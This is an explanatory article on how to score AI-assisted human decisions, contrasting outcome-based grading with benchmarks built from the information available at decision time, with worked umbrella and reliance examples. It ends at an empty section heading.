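# Judging human-AI team decisions by their outcomes or by the information available at the time

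## Two ways to score a decision made under uncertainty

In AI-assisted decision-making, a person receives advice from an AI system and then makes the final choice. A judge may see an algorithm's estimate of the risk that a defendant will miss a court date before ruling on release, and a radiologist may see a model's reading of a chest X-ray before writing a report. Researchers often measure how well these human-AI teams decide by comparing each decision with the realised outcome, meaning what happened or turned out to be true. The share of decisions that match the outcome is called the post-hoc decision accuracy.

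Scoring decisions by their outcomes can count a sound choice as an error and a careless one as a success, because nobody can see the outcome when making the decision. The alternative is to compare the decisions with the best anyone could have achieved using the information available at the time. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) credit this proposal to Kleinberg and colleagues in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*. The two methods can rank the same decisions in opposite orders, as an example with an umbrella shows.

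### The parts of a decision problem

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, put together a definition of a decision problem from statistical decision theory and the economics of information. It has five parts:

- The state is the fact that matters and that the person does not yet know, such as whether it will rain.
- The signal is everything the person can observe before deciding. With an AI system in the picture, that includes the AI's advice.
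- The actions are the choices open to the person.
- The payoff is a number for each combination of action and state, and it reflects how costly each kind of error is.
- The joint distribution gives the probability of each signal occurring together with each state.

The rest of the analysis depends on the joint distribution, which determines how common rain is overall (the prior) and how likely rain is after a particular forecast (the posterior). An ideal decision-maker knows the prior, sees the signal, updates to the posterior by Bayes' rule, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. That action is the right one given the signal, whether or not it then rains.

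Guo and colleagues use these payoffs for the umbrella:

| | Dry | Rain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No umbrella | 0 | −100 |
| Umbrella | −50 | 0 |

If p is the chance of rain, the expected loss is 100p from leaving the umbrella at home and 50(1 − p) from taking it. Taking it is therefore better whenever p is above one third. At a 40% chance of rain, the expected loss is 30 with the umbrella and 40 without it, so the person should take it. It stays dry on six out of ten such days, and on those days the decision counts as wrong under post-hoc accuracy.

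Over many days, this can reverse a ranking. Suppose a reliable forecast gives a 10% chance of rain on half of all days and a 40% chance on the other half, so it rains on 10% and 40% of those days respectively. One person ignores the forecast and never carries an umbrella. Another carries one only on the 40% days.

| | Average payoff | Post-hoc accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never takes the umbrella | −25 | 75% |
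| Takes it at 40%, leaves it at 10% | −20 | 65% |

The second person uses the forecast as well as anyone could but has the lower accuracy. An evaluator who judged only by accuracy would advise this person to stop using the forecast.

Part of the problem is that accuracy treats both errors as equally bad, when getting soaked is twice as bad as carrying an umbrella for nothing. But the problem would remain even if they were equally bad. At a 40% chance of rain, the best choice would then be to leave the umbrella, which would be right on only 60% of those days, and no one with only the forecast could do better. Hullman and colleagues point out that researchers who score on a plain accuracy scale imply that 100% is achievable, even where someone who perceived the information perfectly would fall short of it.

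Like accuracy, the payoff depends on the realised outcome, so on a single day it is just as much a matter of luck. Over many decisions the luck averages out, and the average payoff can be compared with the best average the forecast allows, which is −20 in the example. The perfect-hindsight score, the payoff from always choosing what later proved right, is 0, but the 20-point difference between the two is not due to anyone's mistake.

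This assumes that the person and the evaluator use the same payoffs. Someone told only to be right as often as possible should leave the umbrella at home when the chance of rain is 40%, but an evaluator using the payoffs above would wrongly count this as an error. Hullman and colleagues therefore ask researchers to tell participants the payoffs and to use the same ones when analysing the results.

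### Scoring stated probabilities

Sometimes the person reports a probability and takes no action. Meteorologists were early to face the problem of scoring such reports. Brier (1950) wrote in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that verifying weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, and that much of the difficulty was in agreeing on a scale of goodness.

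A bad scoring rule can reward people for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose someone believes the chance of rain is 40%, and the penalty is the absolute distance between the stated probability and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and dry weather as 0. An honest report of 40% has an expected penalty of 0.48, while a report of 0% has a lower one, 0.40. The Brier score squares the distance, which reduces the expected penalty for the honest report to 0.24 and leaves the penalty for the 0% report at 0.40. Under the Brier score, no other report has a lower expected penalty than the honest one, so the rule is called proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if a forecaster maximises the expected score by issuing the distribution from which the observation comes.

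Stated probabilities also carry more information than choices do. Taking the umbrella reveals only that the person believes the chance of rain is above one third. Given a stated probability, a researcher can work out the best action under any payoffs and score that action. Hullman and colleagues show that this step turns any payoff for actions into a proper scoring rule for beliefs. With the umbrella payoffs, every report above one third receives the payoff for taking the umbrella, and every report below it receives the payoff for going without.

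### Outcome bias

The difference between a good decision and a good result is basic to decision analysis, but people have trouble keeping the two separate when they judge others' decisions. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 undergraduates 15 short medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, although 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician goes ahead with it. The operation succeeds in one version of the case and the man dies in the other, but the two versions are otherwise identical.

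The students rated the decision from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) and were reminded to judge the quality of the thinking behind it. The average rating was 0.85 after success and −0.05 after death. Across seven such pairs of cases, the gap averaged 0.70. Each student rated both versions, and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably narrowed the gap.

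Another experiment in the same paper used money gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man turns down a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, the 40 participants rated this choice 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The students who judged the physician may have suspected that a physician knows things a short case description leaves out, but that explanation is hard to sustain when a fair wheel decides the outcome.

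The effect has held up in larger samples. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, ran a preregistered replication of the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. The gap was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician had made the decision and 0.77 when the patient had. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, included the case in a long survey of 2,058 US adults and found average ratings of 1.66 after success and 0.88 after failure. When the same people answered again some weeks later, the averages were 1.64 and 1.04. In this version, respondents rated the decision lower when the operation was fatal, even though its stated risk was 2%, compared with 8% for the successful operation.

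It is less clear that people judge decisions by their outcomes against their own principles. Baron and Hershey asked their last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no but showed the bias anyway, and one was unsure. In the replication, most people thought outcomes should count. Only 44 answered below the midpoint of the five-point question on this. Those 44 also favoured the successful decision (1.71 against 0.96), but they are a small group to draw conclusions from.

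Even Baron and Hershey accept two legitimate uses of outcomes in judging decisions. An evaluator who does not know what the decision-maker knew can treat a bad result as a clue that the risk was visible beforehand. And over a run of similar cases, people can learn the probabilities from the outcomes. Neither use applied to the bypass case, because the experiment gave the evaluator all the information the physician had. In a hospital or a courtroom, the evaluator usually has to infer what the decision-maker saw, which makes it harder to tell a bad decision from bad luck.

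### Human-AI teams in the laboratory

In a common experiment on human-AI teams, a participant judges a case alone, sees the AI's advice, and then makes a final decision. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) sketches one such design. Two hundred people each read 20 profiles of defendants and predict who will be re-arrested. They then judge the same 20 profiles again with an AI's recommendation, earning 50 cents for each correct answer in this second round. The researcher then has 4,000 final decisions, each recorded with the profile, the person's first judgment, the AI's recommendation, and whether the defendant was re-arrested.

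The person's first judgment shows what they would have decided without help. Researchers use it to compute the reliance level, which is how often the final decision follows the AI when the person's first judgment differed from the AI's. If the two disagree on eight defendants and the person ends up with the AI's answer on six, the reliance level is 75%. The calculation leaves out the other 12 cases because the two agreed from the start, so the final decision can't show whom the person followed.

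In experiments, human-AI teams have not on average achieved complementary performance, which means doing better than both the human alone and the AI alone. Most of this research is motivated by the hope that they can, which is reasonable where each side has something the other lacks, as when a physician knows things about a patient that the structured health record does not contain. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI and found that people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons where the experimenters had also tested the AI alone, teams did worse than the better of the human alone and the AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations. The same three researchers had found a shortfall of 0.23 in 2024, in an almost entirely different set of studies that mostly used older kinds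 of AI. Results vary a great deal between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular task.

### What the yardstick decides

A shortfall of 0.35 means that teams would, on average, have done better by leaving the work to their stronger member. It doesn't measure how much better a team could have done by combining what both members knew, and without that measurement a poor result has several possible explanations.

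The umbrella example has the same ambiguity. A person who sees a forecast every morning might average −25, with an accuracy of 75%. If the forecast varies between 10% and 40% as before, −20 was attainable, and the person lost five points by ignoring the forecast. If the forecast is 25% every day, −25 is the best possible score, the person has done nothing wrong, and only a better forecast would help. If no better forecast is possible, the task itself limits the score. The payoff and accuracy are the same in all three cases, so only the attainable score distinguishes them.

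When the fault lies with the person, comparing their score with the attainable score is a first step toward finding the cause. Hullman and colleagues list four steps at which someone can lose payoff. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella may start with a wrong idea of how common rain is, misread the forecast, revise their belief too little, or correctly conclude that the chance of rain is 40% and still leave the umbrella at home. Misunderstanding the task can contribute to any of these errors. The list makes sense only if the person could in principle have worked out the best choice from what the researchers provided.

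The right remedy depends on the cause of the loss, so researchers who misread the cause will work on the wrong remedy. A person with a wrong idea of how often the AI is right may only need to see its record on past cases, according to the 2024 paper by Guo and colleagues. A person who knows the record and still picks the wrong answer may need stronger incentives, a clearer display, or a procedure that makes them think before answering.

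Sometimes complementary performance is close to impossible, whatever is done to help the participants. Guo and colleagues found this when they reanalyzed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user of both opinions would barely have improved on always following the AI.

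## Why grading reliance on AI case by case misleads

When a human-AI team scores below the AI alone, researchers want to know whether people followed the AI too often or too rarely. A common method is to grade each decision against the outcome. Accepting advice that proves right, or rejecting advice that proves wrong, counts as appropriate reliance. Accepting advice that proves wrong counts as over-reliance, and rejecting advice that proves right counts as under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 papers and finds three grading schemes, all based on whether the advice and the decision proved correct.

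### Grading the outcome or the strategy

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, use the term "outcome-graded reliance" for judging each instance of reliance on AI by its result. They object that people can't tell whether their reliance was appropriate until they know the outcome, and that the same behaviour in the same situation can receive opposite grades.

Their example is a pair of loan applications with identical details. The AI advises that both applicants are unlikely to default, and we can suppose that the loan officer accepts this advice both times. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Under case-by-case grading, the officer relied on the AI appropriately in the first case and over-relied on it in the second. But nothing distinguished the two applications when the officer decided, so only a lucky guess could have earned a good grade on both.

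Fok and Weld would instead grade the strategy. Under strategy-graded reliance, a person should accept the AI's advice when the AI could be expected to do better than they would, and reject it otherwise. In their example, a person has been right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure of an answer, they should take the AI's. The AI will be wrong about once in 100,000 cases, and an evaluator who grades by outcome will call that acceptance over-reliance. If the person went back to their own judgment because of that grade, they would make about 40,000 mistakes in the next 100,000 cases, compared with about one for the AI.

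Another of their examples illustrates the gap between reliance and performance. Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but it explains its answers so well that both can always tell whether it is right. They accept its answer when it is right and otherwise work out their own. If they are as accurate on the images the AI gets wrong as on any others, Avery's team scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% and Blake's scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. Outcome grading gives both a perfect record for reliance, because it counts rejecting a wrong AI answer as correct even when the person's own answer is also wrong.

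Strategy grading would also give both a perfect record, since each follows the AI exactly when the AI can be expected to do better. The example therefore does not favour either way of grading reliance, because any measure of reliance leaves out how good people are at the task alone. Fok and Weld draw a similar conclusion and recommend judging a team by its overall performance instead.

Strategy grading also leaves open what information the expectation should use, and Fok and Weld list several possibilities. Someone who knows only the past accuracy of each side can do no better than always follow the more accurate one, which rules out complementary performance. Someone who can also see the details of the case may do better. For example, experienced photographers usually leave the exposure to the camera but override it in snow, where they know it tends to fail. The AI's answer can also be informative.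 If an AI rarely raises false alarms, a person can accept its positive findings and look closely only at the negative ones. The same decision can therefore be sound for someone who knows little and careless for someone who knows more. If the loan officer had met one of the borrowers, the two applications might no longer have been equivalent.

### An example with 100 disagreements

Suppose a person and an AI answer a long series of yes-or-no questions and disagree on 100 of them, so that exactly one of the two is right each time. Sixty of these cases are routine, and in them the AI has an 80% chance of being right. The other 40 are unusual, and there its chance is only 40%. The person can tell routine cases from unusual ones but has no other clue. Each right answer is worth one point. The numbers of right answers to expect are:

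| | Cases | AI right | Person right | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine | 60 | 48 | 12 | Follow the AI |
| Unusual | 40 | 16 | 24 | Keep own answer |
| All | 100 | 64 | 36 | |

The best policy is to follow the AI only in routine cases, which gets 72 cases right, 48 routine and 24 unusual. Nobody with the same information could expect to do better. Yet an evaluator who grades by outcome would still count 28 errors: 12 of over-reliance, where the AI was wrong in a routine case, and 16 of under-reliance, where it was right in an unusual one.

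Trying to correct these faults makes matters worse. Suppose a designer responds to the 12 cases of over-reliance by adding a warning that makes the person reject the AI in a random half of the routine cases.

| Policy | Right | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the AI in routine cases | 72 | 12 | 16 |
| Follow it in half of the routine cases | 54 | 6 | 40 |
| Always follow it | 64 | 36 | 0 |
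| Never follow it | 36 | 0 | 64 |

The warning halves over-reliance but leads to 18 fewer right answers. It would look like a success in a study that reported only over-reliance. The two policies that eliminate one kind of fault also do worse than the best policy.

The benchmark of 72 depends on the person's ability to recognise unusual cases. Without it, all 100 disagreements would look alike, the AI would have a 64% chance of being right in each, and the best policy would be to follow it every time. The person would then produce the 36 cases of over-reliance in the third row despite making the best decision possible with the information they had. An evaluator can't tell from the record alone whether this person failed to use an ability to recognise unusual cases or didn't have that ability.

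Outcome grading can even point in the wrong direction. Guo and colleagues describe a contradiction in published experiments. When a team beats the human alone but not the AI alone, researchers naturally conclude that people followed the AI too little. But when they apply the usual definition of over-reliance, they find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, and conclude that people followed the AI too much. Suppose a person and an AI disagree in 100 cases, the AI has an 80% chance of being right in each, and the person follows it in 90 of them, chosen at random. On average, the person gets 74 right, but would get 80 right by always following the AI. An evaluator would still count 18 cases of over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and only 8 of under-reliance (rejecting correct advice), even though the person would have done better by following the AI more often.

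### Where the errors come from

Outcomes can still be used to judge performance over many cases, because luck averages out and the average payoff is an unbiased estimate of expected performance. The best policy in the example has an expected score of 72 out of 100, with a standard deviation of about 4.4, so a score of 68 or 76 would be unremarkable. Over 10,000 such cases, the standard deviation falls to less than half a percentage point.

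The benchmark also comes from outcomes. An analyst could only learn that the AI has an 80% chance of being right in routine cases by counting how often it was right in them. Guo and colleagues estimate both the team's performance and the best attainable performance from the same recorded outcomes. They use the outcomes to learn the probabilities, then work out what someone who knew those probabilities would have done.

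Judging each decision by its own outcome is a mistake that more data does not correct, because the evaluator repeats it in every case. Over 10,000 disagreements like those in the example, the evaluator would count about 1,200 cases of over-reliance (12%) and 1,600 of under-reliance (16%) against a flawless decision-maker. A longer series would not lower these rates.

Researchers often then split the cases by whether the AI was right and compute a rate for each group. One scheme that Raees and Papangelis describe does this for cases where exactly one of the person's first answer and the AI's answer was right. It measures how often people switched to the AI's answer when it was right and how often they kept their own when the AI was wrong. In the example, the flawless decision-maker switches in 48 of 64 cases, or 75%, and keeps their own answer in 24 of 36, or 67%. Both rates look mediocre.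 But the person faced routine and unusual cases, and nothing marked the ones where the AI was wrong. Each kind included some cases where it was right and some where it was wrong.

The two rates are informative because, weighted by how often the AI was right or wrong, they add up to the team's score: 0.64 × 75% + 0.36 × 67% = 72%. But it is a mistake to treat the gap between either rate and 100% as a fault that training or a better display could remove.

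A recent experiment shows how hard such rates are to interpret. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged the prices of used cars with an AI that combined an assessment of the photos with an assessment of the specifications. The AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust it more. Yet showing people both assessments made them follow the AI more when the two agreed, and had no effect on how much they followed it when the two disagreed. Appropriate reliance, graded by outcome, went up, though the increase fell just short of statistical significance. Mishra and colleagues attributed the increase to people following the AI more; people did not get better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

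That is what one would expect from an AI that is right 75% of the time. Someone who follows it at random in 70% of cases will have an outcome-graded rate of 60%, and following it in 80% raises the rate to 65%. The extra reliance was not necessarily a mistake. If people working alone would have been right less than 75% of the time and had no way to spot the AI's errors, their best policy was to always follow it. The uninformative agreement would then have moved them toward the right policy for a bad reason. To judge whether the extra reliance was a mistake, an evaluator would need to know what the participants could have worked out from the photos and specifications they had.

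Outcome grading, like a plain accuracy scale, treats 100% as attainable. The flawless decision-maker scores 72%, and the missing 28 points all come from uncertainty that this person could not have reduced. Someone who follows the AI every time scores 64%, and only 8 of the missing 36 points are due to their choices. Outcome grading makes these two look like a poor performer and a slightly poorer one, even though the first reached the attainable maximum and the second gained none of the 8 points available from telling the cases apart.

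As in the umbrella example, equal scores can also reflect unequal performance when the conditions of an experiment differ in difficulty. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on predicting re-arrest and found that scores were similar in two conditions, although the attainable scores differed.

Guo and colleagues point out that even when case-by-case grading uses expectations instead of outcomes, a right-or-wrong grade doesn't distinguish a near-tie from a blunder. If the AI has a 51% chance of being right in a disagreement, a person who rejects its answer loses two percentage points of accuracy. If the chance is 95%, they lose 90. Strategy grading counts either rejection as one case of under-reliance. If neither the person nor the AI has any useful information, every level of reliance does equally well and there is nothing to grade. Guo and colleagues therefore measure the payoff lost,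 which they divide into reliance loss, from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, from following it in the wrong cases.

A score based on decisions alone, though, can't show how a person reached them. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) criticises outcome measures because they cannot separate "active rational reliance" from "passive blind compliance". Comparing payoff with a benchmark can't separate them either. A person who has studied the record of the 99.999% accurate AI and a person who never thinks about it will make the same decisions and lose the same payoff. A researcher has to watch how they work to tell them apart.

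### What outcomes have in their favour

An evaluator can usually observe outcomes without having to work out what the decision-maker knew. In the example, the analyst could compute the benchmark of 72 only after learning that the person could distinguish routine from unusual cases. Outside the laboratory, the evaluator may have only the decision-maker's word for that. Baron and Hershey note that outcomes are especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to deceive evaluators about what they knew.

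Suppose that, in the example, an auditor knows that someone always follows the AI but cannot see which disagreements were unusual. A disagreement picked at random has a 40% chance of being unusual, which would make following the AI a mistake. If the auditor learns that the AI was wrong, that chance rises to 24 in 36, or 67%. The bad result is a reason to look into the case, but there is still a one-in-three chance that the decision was sound.

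Outcomes are also what the people affected care about. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that research on large language models should pay more attention to them. Someone who asks a chatbot for career advice or help with an essay gets a long answer that may be right in parts, and there is often no answer key to grade it against. Ibrahim and colleagues would therefore check whether the person achieved their goal and whether their well-being suffered, if necessary days or weeks later.

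This is a good reason to measure outcomes, but their definitions go further. They suggest calling reliance appropriate if the person relied on the model and got the desired outcome, and over-reliance if the person relied on it and did not. By this definition, someone who takes the model's sound advice to join a healthy company has over-relied if the company then fails for unforeseeable reasons. So has someone who relied on the model and failed but would have failed without it too. Their definition of under-reliance does consider the alternative, since it applies only if relying on the model would have produced the desired outcome. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe over-reliance as relying on a model beyond its warranted capabilities, which is closer to judging the person's strategy. Comparing average outcomes across many users, with and without the model, would answer their question about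 human benefit without grading anyone's individual choice by luck.

For some tasks, it hardly matters whether decisions are graded by their outcomes or by the information available at the time, because people can check the AI's answer before they decide. In Fok and Weld's example, the AI says that a maze has a way out and draws the path. Finding a path may take a long time, but following one is quick. Checking the path changes the AI's chance of being right from, say, 80% or 40% to practically 100% or zero, so what the person can expect matches what turns out to be true. Someone who accepts a wrong answer after such an easy check has made a real mistake. However, the check may only be able to confirm the AI's answer. If the path runs through a wall, the AI's reasoning is bad, but the maze may still have a way out.

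Fok and Weld list 29 tasks on which researchers had tested AI explanations, and judge that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in only five of them. Those five are also the only tasks where they credit explanations with producing complementary performance, meaning that the team did better than both the human and the AI alone. Teams achieved this in three other tasks too, but they also achieved it without explanations. The classification is Fok and Weld's own, so it supports their theory without proving it. But it shows that most of these experiments used tasks where people had to decide under uncertainty, such as predicting whether a defendant will be re-arrested, which nobody can verify in advance.

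Checking also takes time. A person who accepts a highly accurate AI's answer without a ten-minute check may have decided reasonably, even if the check would have exposed an error. The evaluator then has to judge the decision not to check, which was also made under uncertainty.

### A track record as evidence

Someone deciding whether to accept a team's answer, such as a patient given a diagnosis, can't wait for the outcome but may know how the team has done before. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, use this to defend complementary performance as a measure. They start from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. They treat the human and the AI, following a fixed procedure on a given task, as a single belief-forming process. A patient is justified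 in accepting the team's diagnosis if that process is reliable.

Ferrario and colleagues treat a history of outperforming both the human alone and the AI alone as evidence that the process is reliable, though other facts can defeat that evidence. They call the history's role "evidential rather than constitutive". A team can be reliable without such a history. If the AI never errs, no team can beat it, but a person who defers to it is still part of a reliable process. A team can also outperform both the human and the AI and still be unreliable, if all three are bad at the task. Ferrario and colleagues therefore recommend weighing the history alongside other evidence, such as whether the method suits the task, whether it has held up after updates to the AI, and whether the institution trains its staff and monitors errors.

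One example is a forensic examiner who compares voices using a well-validated tool. The examiner and the tool nearly always agree, so working together adds little accuracy, but strict procedures make the results dependable in court. A contrasting example is a student who does mathematics homework with an unreliable chatbot. The student regularly catches the chatbot's errors, and the chatbot sometimes catches the student's. A classmate who wants to copy the answers has some reason to trust them, but not a strong one.

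This defence is compatible with the case against outcome grading. Ferrario and colleagues accept that complementary performance can be measured only after the outcomes are known, and that a decision-maker cannot use it to choose whom to follow in a particular case. They draw conclusions about a process from many outcomes. Averaging supports that use, but one bad result does not show that the patient was wrong to accept the diagnosis.

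Like any comparison of a team with its members, their measure leaves out how well the team could have done. In the example of 100 disagreements, always following the AI gets 64 right, while using the distinction between routine and unusual cases would be expected to get 72 right. A person expected to get 66 right would achieve complementary performance and, over enough cases, would build up the kind of record that Ferrario and colleagues count as evidence of reliability. That person would still be expected to get six fewer right than the available information allowed.

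## Defining the best attainable performance of a human-AI team

In the example of 100 disagreements, the best attainable score was 72 because the person could tell routine cases from unusual ones. The 2024 framework by Guo and colleagues defines this kind of score for experiments in which people see an AI's advice before they decide. It also gives formulas for the two parts of a team's shortfall, reliance loss and discrimination loss.

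The framework builds on an earlier paper, *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023), which compared the average payoff of people who saw a chart with two scores of an imaginary rational agent who knows all the probabilities. The rational benchmark is the agent's score when it uses the chart perfectly. The rational baseline is its score when it can't see the chart and always takes the action that is best on average. In the umbrella example, the benchmark was −20 and the baseline was −25, the score for never taking the umbrella.

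Without a baseline, a high score on an easy task can look impressive. In an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, people used displays of predicted bus arrival times to decide when to go to the stop. With one of the displays, about 80% of decisions earned more than 90% of the optimal payoff. But Wu and colleagues calculated that someone who never looked at the display and always went at the same time could have averaged 90% to 96% of the optimal payoff, depending on the scenario.

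### Choosing whose answer to follow

Guo and colleagues adapted these scores to human-AI teams by separating two jobs that the same person usually does. First, the person and the AI each recommend an answer. Then a decision-maker looks at the case and both recommendations and chooses which one to follow. In the original task of predicting re-arrest, the possible actions are "will be re-arrested" and "will not". In the derived task, they are "follow the human" and "follow the AI", and the payoff is the original task's payoff for the chosen answer.

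This works in experiments where people first answer alone, as long as they then consider both their own answer and the AI's. Guo and colleagues warn that the measure of reliance becomes inaccurate if people copy the AI without thinking or never look at its advice.

Let h be the payoff from the human's answer in a given case and m the payoff from the AI's. The signal, v, consists of the details of the case and both answers, and E stands for the expected average over many cases. The rational baseline is:

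R₀ = max(E[h], E[m])

This is the score of a decision-maker who must commit in advance to one side for every case and picks the side with the higher average. In the example, that means always following the AI, which gets 64 right. The rational benchmark is:

R = E[max(E[h | v], E[m | v])]

Here the decision-maker sees the signal in each case and picks the answer expected to earn more given that signal. In the example, this gives 0.8 × 60 + 0.6 × 40 = 72.

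The attainable gain is Δ = R − R₀, which Guo and colleagues call the value of rational complementation. It is the most a team can expect to gain by choosing between the two answers case by case instead of leaving all the work to its better member. In the example, it is 8. If B is the team's own expected payoff, (B − R₀)/Δ is the share of the attainable gain that the team achieved. The share is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the benchmark, and any share above 0 means complementary performance.

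When the human and the AI agree, the payoff is the same whichever answer the decision-maker picks. These cases cancel out of all these differences, so the example can leave them out. An analyst has to estimate R from a limited sample, which introduces its own errors, but the definition does not depend on the estimation method.

### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

To split the shortfall, Guo and colleagues calculate how well a decision-maker could do while following the AI exactly as often as the team did. The best strategy at a given reliance level, γ, is to rank the cases where the human and the AI disagree by how much better the AI's answer is expected to do, then follow the AI from the top of the list until reaching γ. Guo and colleagues call the resulting score, R(γ), the mis-reliant rational benchmark.

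In the example, the 60 routine cases come first. Following the AI instead of the human in one of these cases raises the expected score by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The remaining cases are all unusual, and following the AI in one of them lowers the expected score by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

| Disagreements in which the AI is followed | Best attainable score, R(γ) | Points below the benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
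| 0 | 36 | 36 |
| 40 | 60 | 12 |
| 60 | 72 | 0 |
| 80 | 68 | 4 |
| 100 | 64 | 8 |

The appropriate reliance level is 60%, and Guo and colleagues define over-reliance and under-reliance as levels above and below it. But 40% and 80% are equally far from 60%, and the first costs three times as much as the second. The formulas therefore use payoff:

Reliance loss = (R − R(γ))/Δ

Discrimination loss = (R(γ) − B)/Δ

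Suppose a team follows the AI in 80 of the 100 disagreements and can expect to get 66 right. The best score at that level of reliance is 68. The reliance loss is (72 − 68)/8, or half of the attainable gain. The discrimination loss is (68 − 66)/8, or a quarter. The team achieved the remaining quarter, since 66 is two points above the baseline of 64.

The team was 66% accurate, which a conventional report would present as 34 points short of perfect. No one with the same information could have gained 28 of those points. The team lost four of the other six by following the AI in 20 too many unusual cases. It lost the last two because it didn't choose the best 80 cases for following the AI. On average, it rejected the AI in two or three routine cases and followed it in as many additional unusual ones.

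The discrimination loss can exceed 100%. A person who follows the AI in 80 randomly chosen disagreements gets 58.4 answers right on average, which is below the baseline. The reliance loss is still 50%, but the discrimination loss is 120%, so the share of the gain achieved is −70%.

This person also shows how the reliance loss can mislead. By the definition, someone who follows the AI 80% of the time when 60% is appropriate relies on it too much. But if they cut back to 60% and still chose at random, their expected score would fall from 58.4 to 52.8. If they followed the AI every time, it would rise to 64. The reliance loss measures how much the wrong level of reliance would lower the score of someone who tells cases apart perfectly. For someone who can't tell them apart at all, moving to the appropriate level can lower the score. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that steps to reduce one loss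 will probably affect the other. A designer who found a 50% reliance loss here and discouraged people from using the AI would do harm unless the same change also taught them which cases were unusual.

An average reliance level can be misleading too. Suppose half of the participants follow the AI in 40 disagreements and the other half in 80, and all of them choose the right cases for their level. Their average level is the appropriate 60%, but the two groups score 60 and 68. The average score is 64, so on average they lose the whole attainable gain. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by using each participant's own reliance level to calculate R(γ).

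Discrimination loss has at least two possible causes, which the framework does not separate. People may misjudge when the AI is likely to be right or when they are likely to be right themselves. Guo and colleagues suggest conveying the AI's accuracy better in the first case and telling people about average human performance on the task in the second. The loss also does not show which piece of information people failed to use. A later measure, complementary information value, addresses this gap.

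### Three yardsticks

Most research on human-AI teams uses a simpler benchmark, the better of the human alone and the AI alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, still defines complementarity as a team loss below the smaller of the two individual losses. For a team that picks one of two answers, that threshold equals the rational baseline.

The perfect-hindsight score is at the other extreme. With the same symbols as before, and for a team that picks one of two answers, it is:

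H = E[max(h, m)]

The three formulas differ only in where the maximum is taken. For the baseline, the decision-maker makes one choice for all cases, after averaging over them. For the benchmark, they make a separate choice for each signal. For the perfect-hindsight score, they choose after seeing how each case turned out. Having more information when choosing can't lower the score, so R₀ is never above R, and R is never above H.

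| Yardstick | Score in the example | A team that can expect 66 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better of human or AI alone | 64 | 2 points above |
| Rational benchmark | 72 | 6 points below |
| Perfect hindsight | 100 | 34 points below |

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, define "complementarity potential" as the difference between the loss of the better member working alone and a loss of zero, which a team would reach by giving the correct answer in every case. This definition uses a standard of perfect hindsight. They note that the correct answer may become known only after the team decides.

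Hemmer and colleagues illustrate this potential with 25 cases. The AI alone gets 13 wrong and the human alone gets 15 wrong, so the potential is 13. In eight of those 13 cases the human has the right answer, and they call this part of the potential inherent. In the other five neither member is right alone, so the team would have to find an answer that neither had proposed. They call this part collaborative. A team that makes nine errors makes four fewer than the AI, so it has realised 31% of the potential.

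Even a careful team would need hindsight to achieve the inherent part. Only the human is right in eight cases, and only the AI is right in ten. If nothing distinguishes the eight from the ten beforehand, the best policy for choosing between the answers is to follow the AI every time, and the attainable gain is zero. If something distinguishes them perfectly, the gain is eight. The counts are the same either way, so nobody can work out the rational benchmark from them.

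In the example of 100 disagreements, the complementarity potential is 36, because the AI alone would get 36 wrong. A flawless decision-maker gains eight of those, or 22%. Hemmer and colleagues call the potential theoretical and think a real team is unlikely to realise all of it, but they also write that teams fall short of the full potential and that people often do not show appropriate reliance. People may well often rely on AI inappropriately, but this doesn't follow from teams falling short, since the flawless decision-maker relies on the AI exactly as much as they should and still leaves 78% of the potential unrealised.

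### Answers that neither side gave

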